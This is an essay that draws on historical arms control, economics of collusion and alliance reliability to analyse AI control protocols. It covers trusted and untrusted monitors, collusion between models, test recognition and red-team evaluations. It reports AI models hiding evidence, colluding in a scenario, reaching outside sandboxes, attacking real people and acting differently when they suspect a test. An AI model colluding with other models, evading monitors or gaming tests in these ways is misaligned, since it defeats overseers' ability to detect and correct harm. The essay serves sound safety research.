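Engineers and officers faced what they called the "always/never" problem. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never explode without such an order. Many measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. A lock that prevents unauthorised use, for example, also prevents authorised use if the code does not arrive.

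General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the military's case in a closed session with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that a nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not fire. He said a rushed device could leave them "disarmed in effect". Holifield partly agreed. He had wanted locks to guard against saboteurs and what he called a colonel's revolt, and saw no need for them on American ships.

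The two dangers can be set against each other. Over a given period, let *u* be the probability that someone tries to use a weapon without authority, *e* the share of such attempts that the lock stops, and *U* the harm from one that succeeds. Let *o* be the probability of a lawful order to fire, *c* the probability that the code fails to arrive, and *F* the harm from a weapon that does not work when needed. Leaving other costs aside, the lock is worth having if

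*euU* > *ocF*.

Suppose that the lock stops 90 per cent of unauthorised attempts. In a quiet year, the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a lawful order is also 1 in 1,000, and the code fails to arrive 10 per cent of the time. The lock then has a 0.09 per cent chance of preventing an unauthorised launch and a 0.01 per cent chance of blocking a lawful one, so it is worth having even if a failure to fire is as harmful as an unauthorised launch. In a war, the chance of an unauthorised attempt might rise to 1 in 100, the chance of a lawful order to 1 in 2, and the chance of a lost code to 30 per cent. The lock would then have a 0.9 per cent chance of preventing an unauthorised launch and a 15 per cent chance of blocking a lawful one, so it would be worth having only if an unauthorised launch is at least 17 times as harmful as a failure to fire.

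The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sensible commander could want locks in peacetime and resent them in war, even though the danger of misuse had increased tenfold. Improving communications may be an alternative to removing the lock, because it lowers *c* and so weakens the case against the lock. Holifield's committee had asked for better communications as well as locks, and Lemnitzer reported that the military was making a great effort to improve communications.

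Governments struck this balance differently in different places. Burr quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who thought American practice for the most destructive weapons leaned much more towards "always". Minuteman missiles in the United States had no locking codes until 1977, according to Blair, and presidents had authorised some commanders in advance to launch weapons. Kennedy's order for Europe did cover American forces, but the United States seems to have accepted "never" more readily where it distrusted the people near the weapon. Military leaders may likewise accept tight limits on an AI model long before they accept similar limits on themselves.

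The state at war would face the same problem in deciding whether unreviewed repairs should go ahead or wait. It could set different rules for different systems, letting minor repairs to an office network go ahead but holding any change to the systems that carry orders to fire until it is reviewed.

### The limits on West German rearmament

West German pilots could sit on alert in aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, but the Paris Agreements of October 1954 barred West Germany from making its own. The Western allies wanted German troops against the Soviet Union less than ten years after Hitler's defeat, and France feared what those troops might one day do. In August 1954, the French parliament had rejected a plan to put them into a joint European army.

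Under the agreements, West Germany joined NATO. It and Italy also joined Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in a defence pact based on Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954). Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. A further list barred it from making long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, and naval mines set off by a ship's magnetism or sound. It could build warships only up to 3,000 tons and submarines only up to 350 tons. The agreements also capped its forces, limiting the army to 12 divisions.

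The Western European Union set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check these promises. *Armaments control*, a history by the research centre CVCE, describes a staff of about 20 experts in Paris. Each year they sent member governments questionnaires about their weapons, factories and defence budgets. They compared the answers with information from NATO, and with information from the United States and Canada about military aid. Teams of three then visited military units, depots and factories, after notifying the government in advance. Under the treaty text published by NATO, the member governments could settle by simple majority any question the agency raised, so West Germany had no veto.

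The agency treated its mainland members alike, at least formally, which made inspection less humiliating for West Germany. But it counted only some weapons, such as guns with a calibre above 90 millimetres, and the stronger members kept it away from what they most wanted to protect. Britain had its home territory exempted from the start, and then argued that its depots on the mainland belonged to NATO. France refused to let inspectors see its nuclear weapons. In 1970 it also omitted from its declaration some Mirage fighters it had built for Israel but not delivered.

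The most serious gap was in the wording of the ban, in which West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons *on its territory*. In 1957 its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, agreed with the French to work together on military technology, including atomic projects, and the French proposed that German scientists come to work in France. On 25 November, France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret agreement on this cooperation, which Western European Union learned of only afterwards. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear part after he came to power in 1958, but not because of anything the inspectors had found. They could have examined every factory in West Germany without discovering the plan, and France, whose fears had led to the limits, was colluding with West Germany.

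NATO command was probably a stronger restraint than the inspections. West Germany placed its combat forces under the Supreme Allied Commander and could not move or use them on the continent without his consent. It had no general staff of its own to plan a separate war. Like American command of South Korea's army, this arrangement made it difficult for the government to act independently. Allied officers also worked with the Germans every day, so they saw much more than a three-person inspection could.

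### How the limits were relaxed

The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) allowed the members to shorten the list of conventional weapons if West Germany asked for it, the Supreme Allied Commander recommended it to meet the needs of the armed forces, and two-thirds of the members voted in favour. This procedure did not apply to the promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons.

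West Germany began using it almost at once. The members allowed the country to make guided anti-tank missiles in May 1958, a training ship above the tonnage limit later that year, and short-range anti-aircraft missiles in October 1959. By that December, West Germany had made three requests and the members had amended the treaty accordingly, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1959).

The members took longer to remove the naval limits. In 1961 they permitted destroyers of up to 6,000 tons. They raised the limit for submarines to 450 tons in 1962, to 1,000 tons in 1963 and to 1,800 tons in 1973. On 21 July 1980 they agreed unanimously to cancel the warship limits, which they had already amended five times, according to Hansard (1980). In June 1984 they lifted the remaining conventional restrictions, on long-range missiles and strategic bombers, but kept the ban on atomic, biological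 and chemical weapons.

One could read this as erosion under threat. The procedure started from military need, so West Germany did not have to show that it had become more trustworthy. Six of the changes came between 1958 and 1963, during the worst of the Berlin crises. The officer who had to recommend them was best placed to enforce the limits, but he also had good reason to want them loosened, because he was responsible for defending Western Europe and stronger German forces made that job easier. For most of those years he was Norstad, who faced the same conflict when he put armed bombs on allied aircraft and objected to State Department inspections.

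But West Germany also gave its neighbours reasons to relax. It rearmed slowly and did not have its 12 divisions until the end of 1963. Most disputes in the agency were between France and Britain, and France came to worry more about having too few British troops than too many German ones. CVCE credits the agency with helping to restore trust between France and Germany. Military need cannot easily explain the last changes either, since by 1984 few people in Western Europe can have thought they needed German strategic bombers.

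The early changes were probably due more to threat, and the later ones more to trust. In 1958 the agency had existed for only three years, too short a time to prove much about West Germany's intentions. By 1980 West Germany's neighbours had seen 25 years of elections, public debate and shared military command. Even then the motives were mixed. The member of Parliament who asked about the cancellation in 1980 wanted to know if it was linked to a change in where the German navy operated.

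How a limit changes may matter as much as why. West Germany's submarine limits were loosened openly. It had to ask to build a larger submarine, and other governments had to vote on a specific tonnage, so everyone knew both the old limit and the new one. During the same years, American custody of nuclear weapons changed through military orders and a generous reading of one word, and the civilians responsible found out later. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the 1960 tour, feared that local pressures would soften custody until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

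A state would have more trouble deciding whether a model had earned its trust than whether an ally had, because the monitoring record may be most of the evidence about the model. Twelve months without an incident would reassure the state somewhat, but much less than the same record from West Germany, whose neighbours could also read its newspapers and talk to its opposition.

### A trusted model with too much to check

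The trusted model in the example could end up in the position of Agnew's sentry. It may be completely loyal and see every repair the suspected model proposes, yet not understand the repairs well enough to notice a harmful one. A sentry with a clear list of authorised flights would have had an easier task than one who had to guess what the pilots intended. The state could similarly have its trusted model check whether each repair matches a reported fault and stays within the affected part of the network. That is easier than judging whether an ingenious repair conceals an attack, though it would miss an attack hidden inside a genuine repair.

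The state could also use equivalents of the coded lock. It might require two officers to approve any change to the systems that carry orders, even if the trusted model rates the change as harmless. This rule does not depend on how capable the trusted model is. The suspected model cannot argue its way past the rule itself, although it might persuade the officers. But the people who write the rules have to foresee which systems matter. If the suspected model can do the same damage through a supply database that nobody thought to protect, the rule will be of little help, just as a ban on making bombs in Germany was of little help against a project in France.

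The trusted model and the reviewers have to judge whatever the rules leave open, and the amount can grow quickly. At present the suspected model proposes 1,000 repairs a day and the reviewers examine 50, or 5 per cent. If an upgrade lets it propose 2,000 and the same reviewers still examine 50, the share they examine falls to 2.5 per cent, even though the protocol has not changed.

The loss of protection may be larger than that. Suppose 2 repairs in every 1,000 are harmful, and the reviewers recognise any harmful repair they examine. The trusted model ranks the repairs by how suspicious they look. It places 80 per cent of the harmful ones in the top 5 per cent, but only 60 per cent in the top 2.5 per cent. Before the upgrade, there are 2 harmful repairs a day, and on average 0.4 escape review. After the upgrade doubles the number of repairs, there are 4 harmful ones a day, and on average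 1.6 escape, four times as many as before.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs proposed per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Repairs that people review | 50 | 50 |
| Share reviewed | 5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful repairs per day | 2 | 4 |
| Share of harmful repairs reviewed | 80% | 60% |
| Harmful repairs that escape review | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The numbers are invented, and a better trusted model would improve them. The state could also make unreviewed repairs wait, but the upgrade would raise the number waiting each day from 950 to 1,950, and in wartime its commanders would want them sooner. Training more reviewers might take months, while installing the upgrade might take an afternoon. To keep reviewing 5 per cent, the state would have to limit the model to 1,000 repairs a day until it had staff for 50 more daily reviews, and until then it would forgo the extra output it had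 upgraded to get.

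## One suspect watching another, and the problem of collusion

To keep up with the upgrade, the state at war could use a second untrusted model, about as capable as the first, to check the repairs. A trusted monitor may pass a harmful repair because it does not understand it, while the second model may understand the repair and still not report it.

Suppose the trusted model recognises 60 per cent of harmful repairs and the untrusted monitor recognises 95 per cent. If the untrusted monitor colludes with probability *k*, it reports 0.95(1 − *k*) of the harmful repairs on average. This is better than the trusted model as long as *k* is below about 37 per cent, so it seems the state could be quite suspicious of the untrusted monitor and still do better by using it.

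The average is misleading, though. The trusted model misses 40 per cent of the harm fairly steadily, while the untrusted monitor catches either nearly everything or nothing, and the state may not know which. The state might accept that gamble for an office network, but a one-in-three chance of having no protection is probably too high for the systems that carry orders to fire. The state could keep the trusted model checking as well. Collusion would then leave the state no worse off than before, unless it had started approving more repairs because it had a better monitor.

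The state can trust an untrusted monitor more when it flags a repair than when it approves one. A monitor that flags a repair can point to the fault, and reviewers can usually confirm a fault more easily than they can find one, whereas an approval gives them nothing to confirm.

### Tirole's supervisor

Economists have studied the same difficulty in workplaces. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper for a 1986 article, describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal benefits from it, and a supervisor tells the principal how well the agent is working. Tirole's examples include a manager who supervises a worker for a shareholder, and a defence department that supervises a contractor for a government.

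In one example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who cannot judge the pieces when they are delivered. An owner who can see every payment can easily get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the reports.

The arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Tirole calls such rewards hidden transfers and notes that they are usually not money. A good report is worth something to the worker, who can share the gain with the engineer. In Tirole's extreme case, in which the owner sees only that the pieces arrive, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner should not hire an engineer. The owner does better if some visible result depends on quality, such as the number of customers who return their goods, because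 the owner can then tie the engineer's pay to that result too.

Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that managers struggled to get information from foremen, who mostly sided with their employees. The foremen may not have needed anything like a bribe to do this, since people who work together every day can make each other's lives easier or harder at no expense.

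Long relationships make collusion easier because each side has time to return favours. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The risk of collusion may also explain why they rely so much on impersonal rules, which give supervisors less discretion and so less to offer in a corrupt deal.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor inspects the work and then misreports it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. In that model, the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Where monitoring is expensive, as it may be for difficult network repairs, a restrainer would also need to check that the monitor is examining the work.

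### When reporting pays better than silence

Suppose a factory owner fines a worker 100 for every faulty batch that a foreman reports. The worker promises the foreman 60 for each one that goes unreported. A foreman on a fixed salary gains 60 by staying silent and nothing by reporting.

The owner could pay the foreman for each report, but could not safely outbid the worker. A reward of 61 would beat the worker's offer, but the worker would pay up to 100 to avoid the fine, so the owner might have to pay more than 100. If the reward is 110, the worker can make a faulty batch on purpose and let the foreman report it. The two then pay the fine out of the reward and share the remaining 10.

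A cheaper method is to plant faulty batches among the worker's own and penalise the foreman for passing one. The owner can also keep the two apart, for example by moving foremen between workshops every week, so that the worker often fails to deliver the promised payment. Let *R* be the reward for a report, *s* the share of faulty batches that the owner planted, *L* the penalty for passing one of those, *B* the payment the worker promises, and *m* the probability that it arrives. Reporting pays better if

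*R* > (1 − *s*)*mB* − *sL*.

The right-hand side is what the foreman can expect to gain from silence. In the table, the owner plants one faulty batch in five and sets the penalty at 200, and separation stops half the payments.

| Owner's measures | Expected gain from silence | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | More than 60 |
| Separation | 30 | More than 30 |
| Planted batches | 8 | More than 8 |
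| Planted batches and separation | −16 | None |

With both measures in place, even a promise of the full 100 would give the foreman an expected gain of zero, so a very small reward for reporting would be enough.

The planted batches work only if the foreman cannot recognise them. A foreman who can ask the worker which batches are genuine will report the planted ones and pass the rest, which is another reason to keep the two apart. If the foreman can spot three planted batches in four without help, only about 6 per cent of the remaining faulty batches are planted. In the case without separation, the foreman's gain from staying silent about those remaining batches rises from 8 to about 45. A state that plants harmful repairs would have the same problem with a monitor that can detect tests.

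Rewards can also encourage false alarms. A foreman who is paid for every report has a reason to report good batches as bad, so the owner has to check some reported batches as well as some unreported ones.

### The promise of September 1914

A month into the First World War, Britain, France and Russia declared that none of them would make peace separately, or propose terms without the agreement of the others. Each had reason to worry that another might settle with Germany. Germany was fighting on two fronts and would have offered good terms for peace on one of them. Britain and Russia had been rivals in Asia until 1907, and Britain and France now depended on Russia to keep a large part of the German army in the east. Russia's task was to fight Germany rather than report on it, but the danger was similar to a monitor colluding with the model it watches, since a partner might come to terms with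 the country it was supposed to hold back.

In addition to the declaration, Britain and France agreed in the spring of 1915 that Russia could have Constantinople and the straits leading to the Black Sea after the war. Russia would get them only if the Allies won, so the promise gave it another reason to keep fighting. German officials tried through a Danish intermediary that year to tempt Russia into a separate peace, but Tsar Nicholas II refused to negotiate.

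The tsar fell in March 1917. The Provisional Government that replaced him kept the promise and launched an offensive that summer, but it failed and the army began to disintegrate. In November the Bolsheviks seized power. They had promised peace and saw the war as a struggle between imperialists, and they published the secret treaties, including the one on Constantinople. They agreed an armistice with Germany in December and signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk on 3 March 1918. Less than three weeks later, Germany attacked in the west with troops it had brought from the east.

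The reward that had helped keep the tsar in the alliance meant nothing to a government that rejected conquest and wanted to leave the war. Exhaustion had also reduced what Russia could do, whoever governed it. Russia accepted terrible terms for a separate peace, losing Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine. The offer had not become more generous, but the Russian government now valued the alternatives differently.

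### How often allies keep their promises

Russia's withdrawal fits a wider pattern. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states fulfilled about 75 per cent of the alliance commitments they made between 1816 and 1944. States were more likely to break a commitment if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they made it. Non-democratic states and major powers also broke more commitments, which Leeds attributes to their facing milder consequences.

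An upgrade could change a monitor the way a revolution changes a government. A state that had tested one version for months would know less than it thought about the next, even if both had the same name and instructions.

Later estimates are lower. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) estimates that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. Reliability was lower after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, although a few closely related cases account for much of the difference. The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank, cites a study in which states honoured 66 per cent of commitments before the Second World War and 22 per cent afterwards.

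These figures cover only alliances that a war has tested, as Storm (2023) points out in *Measuring alliance reliability*. They omit any alliance so convincing that nobody attacks its members. The usual definition of reliability also requires a state to join its ally's war, so it ignores lesser help. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's government, American warships escorted supply convoys towards them, but the United States did not go to war. One study implies that, by the usual definition, the United States has not fulfilled any alliance commitment since 1945. Storm suspects that allies are more reliable than such figures suggest.

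Russia would also look like a dependable ally in 1914 if we counted only whether a state joined a war, since it fought for more than three years before leaving.

The figures are also some evidence of how long a bargain between two colluding suspects might last. No court can make a state honour an alliance, yet states kept most of their wartime promises, at least until 1945. A restrainer would therefore be unwise to assume that two colluding parties will soon betray each other just because no one can enforce their bargain. The inference is loose, because states have reputations to protect, and keeping a secret bargain does little for anyone's reputation.

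### The pact of August 1939

In 1939 Britain and France had no promise from the Soviet Union, but the hostility between Adolf Hitler and Joseph Stalin looked like a good substitute. Hitler had built his career on hatred of communism, and Germany had signed a pact with Japan against the Communist International in 1936. Many British and French officials thought the two dictators were very unlikely to reach an agreement. Each would presumably keep the other in check, whether or not the western powers offered anything in return.

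Britain guaranteed Poland's independence in March. In April the Soviet Union proposed an alliance with Britain and France, and the three governments negotiated through the summer, though the British and French showed little urgency. When they sent a military mission in August, it travelled by slow merchant ship. Its British leader, Admiral Reginald Drax, arrived without written authority to negotiate. Marshal Kliment Voroshilov asked whether Soviet troops could cross Poland to fight Germany, and the mission had no answer because Poland refused to let them in.

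Germany made Stalin a better offer. On 23 August its foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, flew to Moscow and signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol divided Poland between the two countries and placed Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere. In Tirole's terms, the protocol was a hidden transfer. Britain and France were asking Stalin to risk an immediate war with Germany, while Hitler was offering him territory to stay out of one. Historians still disagree about whether a better western offer would have persuaded Stalin.

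The hostility between the two countries was real, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later. But in the meantime they cooperated against third parties, since both wanted to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe that Britain and France were trying to preserve. Similarly, two AI models with incompatible goals could both gain from weaker monitoring and leave their own conflict until later.

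The day after the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939, Hans von Herwarth, an anti-Nazi diplomat at the German embassy in Moscow, described its secret terms to an American diplomat, Charles Bohlen. States need negotiators, interpreters and clerks to collude, and any of them may object and reveal the secret. Two AI models might collude without involving anyone who could expose them.

### Two models under government supervision

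The AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs includes an attempt to use one suspect against another. In October 2027, a leaked memo suggests that Agent-4, the leading American company's most capable model, is misaligned. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from a rival company, to test each other. The Department of Energy supervises the tests and obtains both models' memories and records. To prevent collusion, it runs fresh copies of the models that have no contact with their other copies.

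The two models run hundreds of tests in a week, including some that human researchers could not have designed alone. Elara-3, which is honest, grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records and points out everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done, so the human scientists get an ambiguous result.

The separation worked in this story, because the two models did not collude. But officials could expect one model to accuse the other whether the accuser was honest or hostile, so an accusation alone told them almost nothing. They could learn something only from evidence they could check themselves, and Agent-4 was better at hiding evidence than Elara-3 was at finding it.

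The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and has it shut down, but lets Elara-3 continue under strict control protocols. Having two suspects makes the shutdown an easier decision, because the government still has a capable model afterwards. A state with only one model, also under suspicion, would give up much more by shutting it down.

In the scenario, Chinese government hackers steal a copy of Agent-4, and the Chinese company tells its own model, Deep-1, to learn from it. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It secretly colludes with Agent-4, then encourages Chinese experts to doubt the American test results. When the two models later propose a bargain to Elara-3, Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House. A fictional story cannot show how real models would behave, but this one identifies a weakness that separation would not fix. Keeping the models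 apart can prevent a bargain, but the honest model may still fail to persuade people.

### Copies, isolation and rewards

Unlike the worker in the factory, who had to pay for the foreman's silence, two copies of the same model may be able to collude without any payment. If the harmful repair would further both copies' goals, the monitor benefits from passing it even if the other copy is never told. In the formula, *B* becomes the monitor's own stake in the result, and *m* is close to 1 because nobody has to deliver a payment. Preventing the copies from communicating would then do little to stop the collusion.

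A state that uses untrusted monitoring should therefore prefer a monitor from a different developer, as the President does in the scenario. This reduces the risk but cannot remove it. Developers often use similar data and methods, so their models might acquire similar faults. Models with different goals might also share an interest in escaping control, as Germany and the Soviet Union shared an interest in dividing Poland.

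The designers of the arrangement have some advantages that no employer or ally has had. They can start a new copy of the monitor for each repair, with no memory of earlier repairs. This prevents the long relationships that Tirole blames for much collusion, and does so far more thoroughly than moving a foreman to another workshop. They can also withhold the name of the model that proposed a repair, although a capable monitor might guess it.

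An isolated monitor will probably flag more harmless repairs, because it cannot settle a doubt by asking the model that wrote the repair, as human engineers often do with a colleague. Those flags will take up some of the 50 reviews that the state's experts can manage each day. During an enemy attack on the state's networks, a commander could easily decide to let the two models talk. That would speed up repairs but remove the main barrier to collusion.

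Developers can also train a model by giving it a higher score when it reports harmful work and a lower one when it misses some. An owner can be fairly sure that a foreman likes money, but developers cannot be sure that a model trained this way values honest reporting, because the suspected model's training may have failed in the same way. If the monitor does not care about its score or about being replaced, *R* and *L* are both zero. Planted repairs would then no longer deter it from colluding, though they could still show the state that it had colluded.

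Something other than another suspect has to do the final check. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include methods for verifying oversight that developers have handed to AI systems. One simple method is for people to examine a random sample of the repairs that the monitor has passed. Suppose the suspected model proposes 1,000 repairs a day, of which 2 are harmful, and the monitor passes both. If the reviewers spend all their time on random checks, they can examine 5 per cent of the repairs. Assuming they recognise any harmful repair they see, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching one on the first day, but a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one within 30 days.

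By then about 60 harmful repairs would have gone through, and the reviewers would have had no time for the repairs that the trusted model flagged. Random checks are also much less likely to catch a monitor that colludes rarely. If it reported honestly for months and then kept silent about one repair to the system that carries orders to fire, the checks would miss that repair 95 per cent of the time. The state could reduce that risk by having people examine every change to that system, but this would use up reviews it needs elsewhere.

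## Testing the restraint before relying on it

Random checks would reveal a colluding monitor only after harmful repairs had gone through. Before relying on a protocol, the state at war would want to know whether its model is loyal, and whether the protocol would prevent harm if it were not. A loyal model may work for years under a useless protocol, and the model's good record would make the protocol look effective.

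American diplomats could easily misjudge whether Syngman Rhee meant to march north, but they could calculate how far his army would get without American fuel from its stocks and the distances involved. A control evaluation is more like the fuel calculation, because it measures how much harm a model could do if it were hostile.

### What a friendly act reveals

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains how states that mistrust each other can build trust. An aggressor can promise peace as easily as a peaceful state can, so promises are weak evidence of intentions. A friendly act is good evidence only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd concludes that reassurance is possible when trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

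A simplified version shows how large the risk has to be. Suppose a state is considering withdrawing troops from a border. Its rival responds in kind with probability *p*. If the rival does, a trustworthy state gains *G*. An untrustworthy state gains a smaller amount, *H*, because it wanted to dominate its rival and has just withdrawn the troops it needed for that. If the rival takes advantage instead, either kind of state loses *L*. Only a trustworthy state will withdraw if

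*pH* < (1 − *p*)*L* < *pG*.

Suppose *p* is 60 per cent, *G* is 10 and *H* is 5. A trustworthy state then expects to gain 6 from the rival's cooperation, and an untrustworthy one expects to gain 3.

| Troops withdrawn | Loss if the rival takes advantage | Expected loss | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 2 | 0.8 | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Many | 10 | 4 | Withdraws | Refuses |
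| Nearly all | 20 | 8 | Refuses | Refuses |

If a state withdraws only a few troops, its rival learns nothing about its intentions, because an aggressor would do the same. Withdrawing nearly all of them would convince the rival, but even a peaceful state would find that too dangerous.

Kydd applies the argument to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions in place.

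Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a dispute among scholars over how often states can find such a gesture. Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing. Their critics reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be credible but is still safe enough to make.

### Models that suspect a test

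A developer can test a model's loyalty by giving it a staged chance to misbehave. A hostile model that recognises the test gives up almost nothing by behaving well, because the opportunity is not real, just as a state gives up little by withdrawing only a few troops.

Suppose the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is hostile. A loyal model always passes the test, and a hostile one passes only if it recognises the test. A pass reduces the state's suspicion to about 2 per cent if a hostile model would recognise 20 per cent of such tests, but only to about 9 per cent if it would recognise 90 per cent. Repeating the test may not help much, since the model could recognise the same clues each time.

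The AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what software can reach. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), published by the news site Help Net Security, reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. These results are hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

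Better training may well explain the large fall from 39 per cent, but a greater ability to recognise tests could also explain some of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, after an incident during one of its own tests of Mythos 5, disagreed with Anthropic about which explanation accounts for the better behaviour of newer models.

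Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of its behavioural audits using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

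It is not obvious which way a model's behaviour will shift when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when its instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

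In other cases, models behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In an incident at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

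The sandbox figures therefore do not show that Mythos 5.2 is loyal, nor are they evidence that it is hostile. They are also a poor guide to how well a control protocol would restrain it, because the test measured what the model did, not what it could have done if it had been trying to cause harm. The results also depend on what is counted. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic test of this kind, recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

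### Why loyalty is expensive to prove

By Kydd's argument, good behaviour is most informative when a hostile model would have to give up something that serves its goals. To test a model this way, the state would have to give it a real opportunity to do harm, which a hostile model might take. The state could limit the damage by offering only small opportunities, such as access to an office network, but a hostile model might pass those up and still do harm when a better one came.

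A long record of cooperation may be worth more than this suggests. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public position, which other scholars had dismissed as cheap talk. A hostile state that keeps up such a position has to make its real policy in secret, which hampers that policy. For example, a government planning a war may have to hide its plans from some of the ministries and allies that would carry them out.

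A hostile model can probably hide its hostility more easily than a government can, since it has no ministries to coordinate. Close monitoring can make this harder. If the model could avoid suspicion only by limiting its harmful repairs to ones that did little damage, the state would be safer even without knowing whether the model was loyal.

Casper and Mindermann want researchers to develop tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. A control evaluation partly meets this need, because a red team told to attack has no reason to behave well. Suppose the state's red team hides 60 harmful repairs among genuine ones and the protocol catches them all. A protocol that missed 5 per cent of harmful repairs would catch all 60 less than 5 per cent of the time, so the state can be fairly confident that its protocol's miss rate is lower than that.

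With 2 harmful repairs a day, a protocol that missed 5 per cent would still let one through about every ten days. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the red team thought of. The state could ask the suspected model to suggest others, but the model might withhold its best ideas.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even when a red team does its job well, the organisers can waste the result. Millennium Challenge 2002 was the largest joint experiment the American armed forces had ever conducted, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. Congress had ordered it, and preparations took more than two years. In July and August 2002, over 13,500 personnel took part from 25 locations, using both live forces and computer simulation.

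The main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly through better information and closely coordinated attacks. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue confronted Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red's forces.

Blue opened with a diplomatic ultimatum, which convinced Van Riper that an attack was coming, so he decided to strike first. He sent his orders by motorcycle courier instead of radio to keep Blue from intercepting them. Red then fired a large salvo of cruise missiles at the American fleet while small boats attacked it at close range. The missiles overwhelmed the ships' defences. By the usual count, Red sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

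A fault in the simulation helped Red by preventing Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But the fault made little difference, according to Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a memorandum that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare removed every hit by those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship.

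The exercise's controllers nevertheless ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and put the rest of the fleet back into the exercise. Van Riper wrote that they based the figure of four on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

### The limits on Red

Even before Red's attack, the controllers had forbidden it to lay mines or fire on Blue's ships as they sailed into the Gulf. Red also could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there were too few staff to run the simulation around the clock.

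After the attack the controllers also rewrote the rules for night fighting twice in two days, and one version allowed Blue but not Red to start combat on land. On 29 July the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending instructions to Red's forces through the officer playing their chief of staff. The controllers ordered Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and not to shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's paratroopers and marines. Van Riper complained that Blue no longer faced an enemy that could think and adapt.

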